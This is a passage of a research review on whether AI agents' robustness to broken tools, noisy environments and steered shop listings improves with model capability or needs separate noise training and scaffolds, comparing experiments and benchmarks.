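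### Which faults do stronger models handle better?

Whether stronger models cope better depends on the fault, and researchers tested different faults on different models. In the table, a "stronger" model is one that scores higher on the same test without faults.

| Fault | What the agent has to do | Do stronger models lose a smaller share? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single error, such as a timeout | Repeat the call | No clear pattern | Nine (Zhu and colleagues) |
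| Rate limit | Wait, then repeat the call | Unknown | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, not compared on this fault (Gupta) |
| Missing tool with a direct substitute | Switch to the other tool | No clear pattern, and most models lose little | Seven of the same nine (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Missing tool that takes several others to replace | Make a new plan | No clear pattern, and every model loses about half or more | Seven of the same nine (Zhu and colleagues) |
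| Absurd result | Notice it, then repeat the call or switch tools | Not with an ordinary prompt, but mostly yes with a warning | Nine (Zhu and colleagues) |
| False fact in a search result | Check it against another source | Unknown | Complete figures for GLM-4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Wang and colleagues) |
| Stale data or a changed format | Notice the change and adapt to it | Unknown | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, only as part of a mixture (Gupta) |
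| Mixture of errors, false results and clutter | Depends on the fault | Somewhat in customer service and everyday errands, but not in search | Seventeen, eight of them in two modes (Wang and colleagues) |

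## Does robustness come with capability, or does it need separate work?

A stronger model may lose less performance when tools break because it is better at everything, or because its developer deliberately trained it with broken tools. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to work on robustness or wait for the next model. Comparisons of released models can't separate these explanations. Experiments that change one model's training or scaffold are more informative, because these changes can improve robustness while leaving the model's general ability roughly unchanged.

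### Would a perfect model be robust?

Rabanser and colleagues raise an objection to their own work, which is that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately because models are getting more accurate and reliability will come with accuracy. A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, since every repeated run ends the same way, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. They compare this to a familiar point about fairness, that a classifier that makes no errors can't make more of them about one group of people than another.

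They reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it. They expect this to last because researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, one agent may always fail the same tasks, which a company can identify and give to people, while another with the same score may fail different tasks on each run.

This reply is too weak for robustness. Researchers calculate consistency and calibration from the same clean runs as accuracy, so a perfect clean score largely determines both. Robustness also depends on runs in the changed environment. If the clean score C is 1, the ratio P / C equals P, the score in the changed environment, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues do add that an accurate model can degrade sharply under small changes, but that is as true at 100% accuracy as at 60%.

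For example, GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort bought the best product in all 60 clean runs in Li and colleagues' general-retail shop, but in only 51.7% of runs with steering on. Sponsored slots alone cut its success rate to 63.3%, so a large drop didn't require an unusual combination of tricks. In the same shop, the success rate of Fara1.5-27B, a model built specifically to operate computers, fell from 81.7% to 3.3%.

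Perfect accuracy could instead mean success under all conditions, which would make a perfect model robust by definition. But nobody could know that a model was perfect without testing it in changed environments, and the argument was meant to make that testing unnecessary.

### What each side predicts

A more plausible version of the capability view, which doesn't require a perfect model, assumes that noticing a nonsensical result or finding another route takes the same judgment as solving the task. It also assumes that improving this judgment on tasks where the environment works as expected improves it when something goes wrong. If so, models that score higher in the unchanged environment should lose a smaller share of their successes when it changes, even if no one works on robustness.

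People who think robustness needs separate work can accept that the skills overlap, but they doubt that ordinary training develops them. If every tool works during training, checking a result never earns a reward, and a model can become very good at tasks without learning to check. Ordinary improvement would then raise clean and perturbed scores in about the same proportion, and the share of the clean score lost under perturbation would fall only when developers worked on robustness directly.

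In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reliability will hold back the use of agents unless researchers and developers treat it as a separate goal. They say they could be wrong if accuracy gets so high that nobody minds how the remaining failures happen. For agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences, they put that level at 99.9% to 99.999%, or one failure in 1,000 to 100,000 runs, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. Confirming even the lower figure with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would have to include the conditions the agent will meet in use.

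Reliability might also be improving quickly in absolute terms, even if accuracy is improving faster. Extending the trend in Rabanser and colleagues' data as a straight line gives fully reliable agents in about three years. They reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Both forecasts are for the overall reliability score, which gives little weight to faults and environment changes, so neither is much help in predicting brittleness. The post leaves open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will improve agents across the board, or whether each weakness will need painstaking work.

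### Training with broken tools

An experiment in *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on these predictions. It used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the behavior in its better attempts more likely. One version of each model trained with working tools and clear requests. Another trained by the same basic method, but a separate language model interfered with some of the attempts by making tools return errors, cut-off results, misleading information or needless detail, and by making simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded. The interference did not change the goal of any task.

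The noise increased in stages. Each model made 64 attempts at a task. All of them were clean at the start of training, and later up to half had noise. When the success rate with a given kind of noise came within five percentage points of the clean rate, the researchers considered the model adapted and made that noise more common and more severe. This rule uses the absolute drop, so it has the same weakness. A model that solves 4% of clean tasks can drop by at most four points, so it would count as adapted even if it failed every noisy attempt.

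Training also had to give enough credit for succeeding despite noise. The method scores each attempt by comparing its reward r with the average reward μ in its group, scaled by the group's standard deviation σ:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Chen and colleagues group clean and noisy attempts separately. Suppose 80% of clean attempts and 40% of noisy ones succeed. In a group of only noisy attempts, a success has an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about 1.2, where 0.4 is the group's average and 0.49 is its standard deviation. If one group contained equal numbers of clean and noisy attempts, the average would be 0.6, and a noisy success would have an advantage of about 0.8, the same as a success on the easier clean version.

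The researchers tested the models on AgentNoiseBench, the benchmark that Wang, Chen and colleagues used to compare thinking modes. The table averages results across six kinds of task, including airline bookings and food delivery.

| Model and training | Clean score | Score with noise | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
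| Qwen3-8B, trained with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

Training without noise raised the smaller model's clean score by nearly half, but the model still lost 23% of its score under noise, the same share as before training. Quadrupling the model's size didn't reduce that share either. Adding noise to the training raised clean scores by less than two more points but cut the share lost by about nine percentage points. The share fell for both models on all six kinds of task.

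Three of the models also have almost the same clean score, between 28.6% and 29.9%, so their scores with noise can be compared directly. When tested with noise, the 8B model trained with noise scored 25.9%, compared with 22.1% for the 8B model trained without noise and 21.5% for the untrained 32B model. In this experiment, large gains in capability did not make the models less brittle, but training with noise improved robustness with little extra capability.

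It is less clear how far the benefit extends. Several of the same researchers built AgentNoiseBench, and they trained the models on the same kinds of faults that it tests. The training tasks were synthetic and separate from the test tasks, so the models did apply what they had learned to new tasks. But these scores don't show whether the training would help with an unfamiliar kind of noise, such as a redesigned web page. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures, and testing on noise absent from training would help rule that out. Both models are also far weaker than current frontier models, which may have more or less to gain.

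On retail tasks, the untrained 8B model made 7.1 tool calls per task in clean runs and 13.9 with noise. Training without noise barely changed the number of calls in noisy runs (13.7), while training with noise lowered it to 11.4. Some of the avoided calls were probably pointless repeats. Every call is another chance for a fault, so part of the improvement may come from making fewer calls rather than from handling each fault better.

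### When training on altered environments backfires

Too much noise in training can also do harm. When Chen and colleagues put noise in every attempt instead of at most half, the 8B model solved only 14.8% of clean delivery tasks and 13.3% of noisy ones, little better than with no training at all. The model trained without noise solved more of the noisy tasks (16.0%), even though its relative degradation was 25%, compared with 10% for the model trained with noise in every attempt. The 10% figure is low because that model did poorly even on clean tasks, much as the image classifiers looked robust because their ordinary accuracy had fallen.

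For *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B on web pages with different combinations of new styling, smaller text and a 70% zoom. None of the training sets improved the model's accuracy on average, and training on 25,000 examples lowered it more than training on 6,500. On zoomed-out pages with direct instructions, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2% after training on the larger set, even though that set included zoomed-out pages.

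The researchers suspect their training method rather than the varied screens, because training on 25,000 real examples from existing datasets also made the model worse. To save computing power, they trained a small add-on of about 3 million parameters, equal to 0.042% of the model's total, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model's accuracy fell most on the kinds of change it had practiced, which suggests that it learned quirks of the altered pages rather than to ignore the alterations.

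They also trained the model to reproduce the correct click position as text. This penalizes a click a few pixels away, even if it would still hit the button, because the numbers differ. GTA1, which was rewarded when its clicks landed on the target, was more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5 but not clearly less sensitive to zoom. None of these experiments combined that kind of reward with deliberately altered pages in a comparison like the one by Chen, Cai and colleagues.

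### A shopping procedure that strong models can use

Changing the scaffold is a cleaner test than retraining because the model stays the same. Li and colleagues added a procedure to their shopping agents' scaffold to address the weaknesses they had found. Before browsing, the agent writes down the user's requirements and preferences, along with any priorities the user stated, and this record stays fixed. Before buying, the agent can call a checking tool that makes it explain why it has searched widely enough and consider whether any missing or conflicting fact could change its choice. The scaffold contains no information about which product is best.

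The researchers also tested a version that only put the advice in the prompt, to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the advice it contains. The table shows how often each agent bought the best product with steering on.

| Model | Shop | Ordinary scaffold | Advice in the prompt | Added procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high effort | 2,112 products | 0.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |
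| GPT-5.6-Terra, low effort | About 70 products | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | About 70 products | 0.0% | | 4.2% |

Sol's result is the most convincing because Sol could already search the large catalog without steering. Under steering, it lost all of its successes before the procedure was introduced. With the procedure, it succeeded in 12 of 15 steered runs, so it lost at most 20% of them.

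Extra time doesn't explain the improvement. In the smaller shop, runs with the procedure took 2.6 times as long as ordinary runs, but runs with the advice took 2.2 times as long and improved much less. In the large catalog, the checking tool alone raised Sol's success rate to 66.7%, while the written record alone raised it to only 6.7%. Sol sometimes searched more widely before it used the tool, so having to justify the search later may have been enough to keep it from stopping early.

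Terra's improvement is harder to interpret, because the steered scores don't show how much of it came from better shopping in general. Qwen3.5-27B's low score with the procedure, two successes in 48 runs, is also hard to interpret. The model may have been unable to follow the steps, or unable to find the best product even in a neutral shop.

Li and colleagues then tried to teach Qwen3.5-27B the procedure. They first trained it on examples that Sol had produced in a separate synthetic environment. Then they let the model shop for laptops on its own and had Sol, using the procedure, show what it would have done at each point. This second stage gave the model practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which polished examples rarely contain. The resulting model, CAVEAT-27B, bought the best product in 11 of 48 runs (22.9%) on tasks that didn't involve laptops. On four tasks in a mock marketplace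 for short stays, it succeeded in two of 12 runs, while the original model never succeeded.

CAVEAT-27B is a poor example of robustness without capability. Targeted training helped this weak model, but its scores are still low, and it learned from Sol, a much stronger model, so the training depended on Sol's ability to shop.

### Does separate work pay more on a stronger model?

In the shops, the added procedure helped the strong models far more than the weak one. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tool-fault experiments. A warning about unexpected data greatly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro handle absurd values but did nothing for MiniMax-M2.7, which had a lower clean score. A warning or procedure only tells a model when to check, and the model must still be able to recognize a wrong answer.

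Noise training doesn't fit this pattern, because it raised the noisy scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B by the same proportion, 17%, compared with training without noise. Scaffolds may depend more on the model's strength because they mostly draw on abilities it already has, whereas training can give it a habit it lacks. This explanation is tentative, since one experiment covered only two model sizes and the others only a handful of models.

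The two positions are compatible, because a model may need general ability to recognize a misleading price and separate work to make it check for one. Sol at high effort had the ability but didn't use it in the large catalog until Li and colleagues changed the scaffold.

If stronger models have more unused ability, the choice of scaffold should matter more for them, even on ordinary tasks. *ShellBench* tested models in up to five scaffolds and found that the scaffold mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. Overall, the choice of model still mattered more than the scaffold. Muse Wonder Full passed 56% of attempts in a scaffold called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but worse in Claude Code.

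Other benchmarks don't clearly agree. *UniClawBench*, with 400 real-world tasks, found that the scaffold had a stronger influence than the model. Such rankings depend on which models and scaffolds are tested. Average scores for the *ShellBench* models ranged from 19% to 62%, so the choice of model could explain much of the variation there. In PawBench, described by AgentScope, a maker of agent software, Claude Opus 4.6's score varied by only 2.4 points across three scaffolds. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, with a slightly lower average, varied by 9.5 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro varied by 2.0. Sensitivity to the scaffold may therefore depend more on the particular model than on its strength.

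A scaffold can also raise scores without making agents more robust. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of them in a scaffold called OpenClaw, but 39.2% when it had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Most of the advantage came from ready-made recipes for common chores. It disappeared on tasks without a recipe, where most models did worse in OpenClaw than with the plain setup.

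Those recipes contain someone else's solution to a known task, so they may stop working when the task changes. The shopping procedure contains no solutions and only makes the agent check its work. Whether a scaffold supplies solutions or makes the agent check its work probably matters more for robustness than how much it raises the average score. None of these general benchmarks can confirm this, because they compare scaffolds on the same tasks without also testing a perturbed version of each task.

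### Why released models can't settle the question

Comparing released models would be a fair test of the capability view if developers trained them all in equally tidy environments. If some developers already train with faulty tools, part of their newer models' robustness comes from that separate work. A trend across released models would then reflect both capability and this training.

In the noise-training results, Qwen3-32B lost 24% of its successes when trained without noise and 15% when trained with it. Qwen3-8B trained without noise lost 23%. An outsider who could see only the 8B model trained without noise and the 32B model trained with it could wrongly conclude that larger models are less brittle, since the 32B model also has the higher clean score. In this case, the training accounts for the whole difference in losses.

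Capability could also look less helpful than it is if a developer gave extra robustness training to a small customer service model but not to its larger general-purpose model. Differences in training might explain some of the odd results in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, though we can't tell from the scores alone. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have nearly equal general scores but a large gap on APEX-Agents.

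Some developers seem to be working in this direction. Several of the noise-training researchers are at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that develops the LongCat models. Chen and colleagues say that effective agent training relies on diverse interactive environments, and cite technical reports on LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Training with many different tools could make a renamed field or an unfamiliar layout less of a problem, though it isn't the same as training with broken tools.

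Rabanser and colleagues also see indirect signs. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated and violate fewer safety constraints, but their consistency has hardly improved. One might expect general progress to improve all three, so the researchers suspect that developers have trained for some and not others. They can't confirm this because the companies behind the leading models don't disclose enough about their training.

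To separate the effect of capability from that of robustness training, a developer could train matched versions of a large model with and without environmental noise, then publish both clean and perturbed scores. Companies that only want to use the model don't need to know where its robustness came from, but developers do, because one who assumes it comes automatically with scale might cut the training that produced it.
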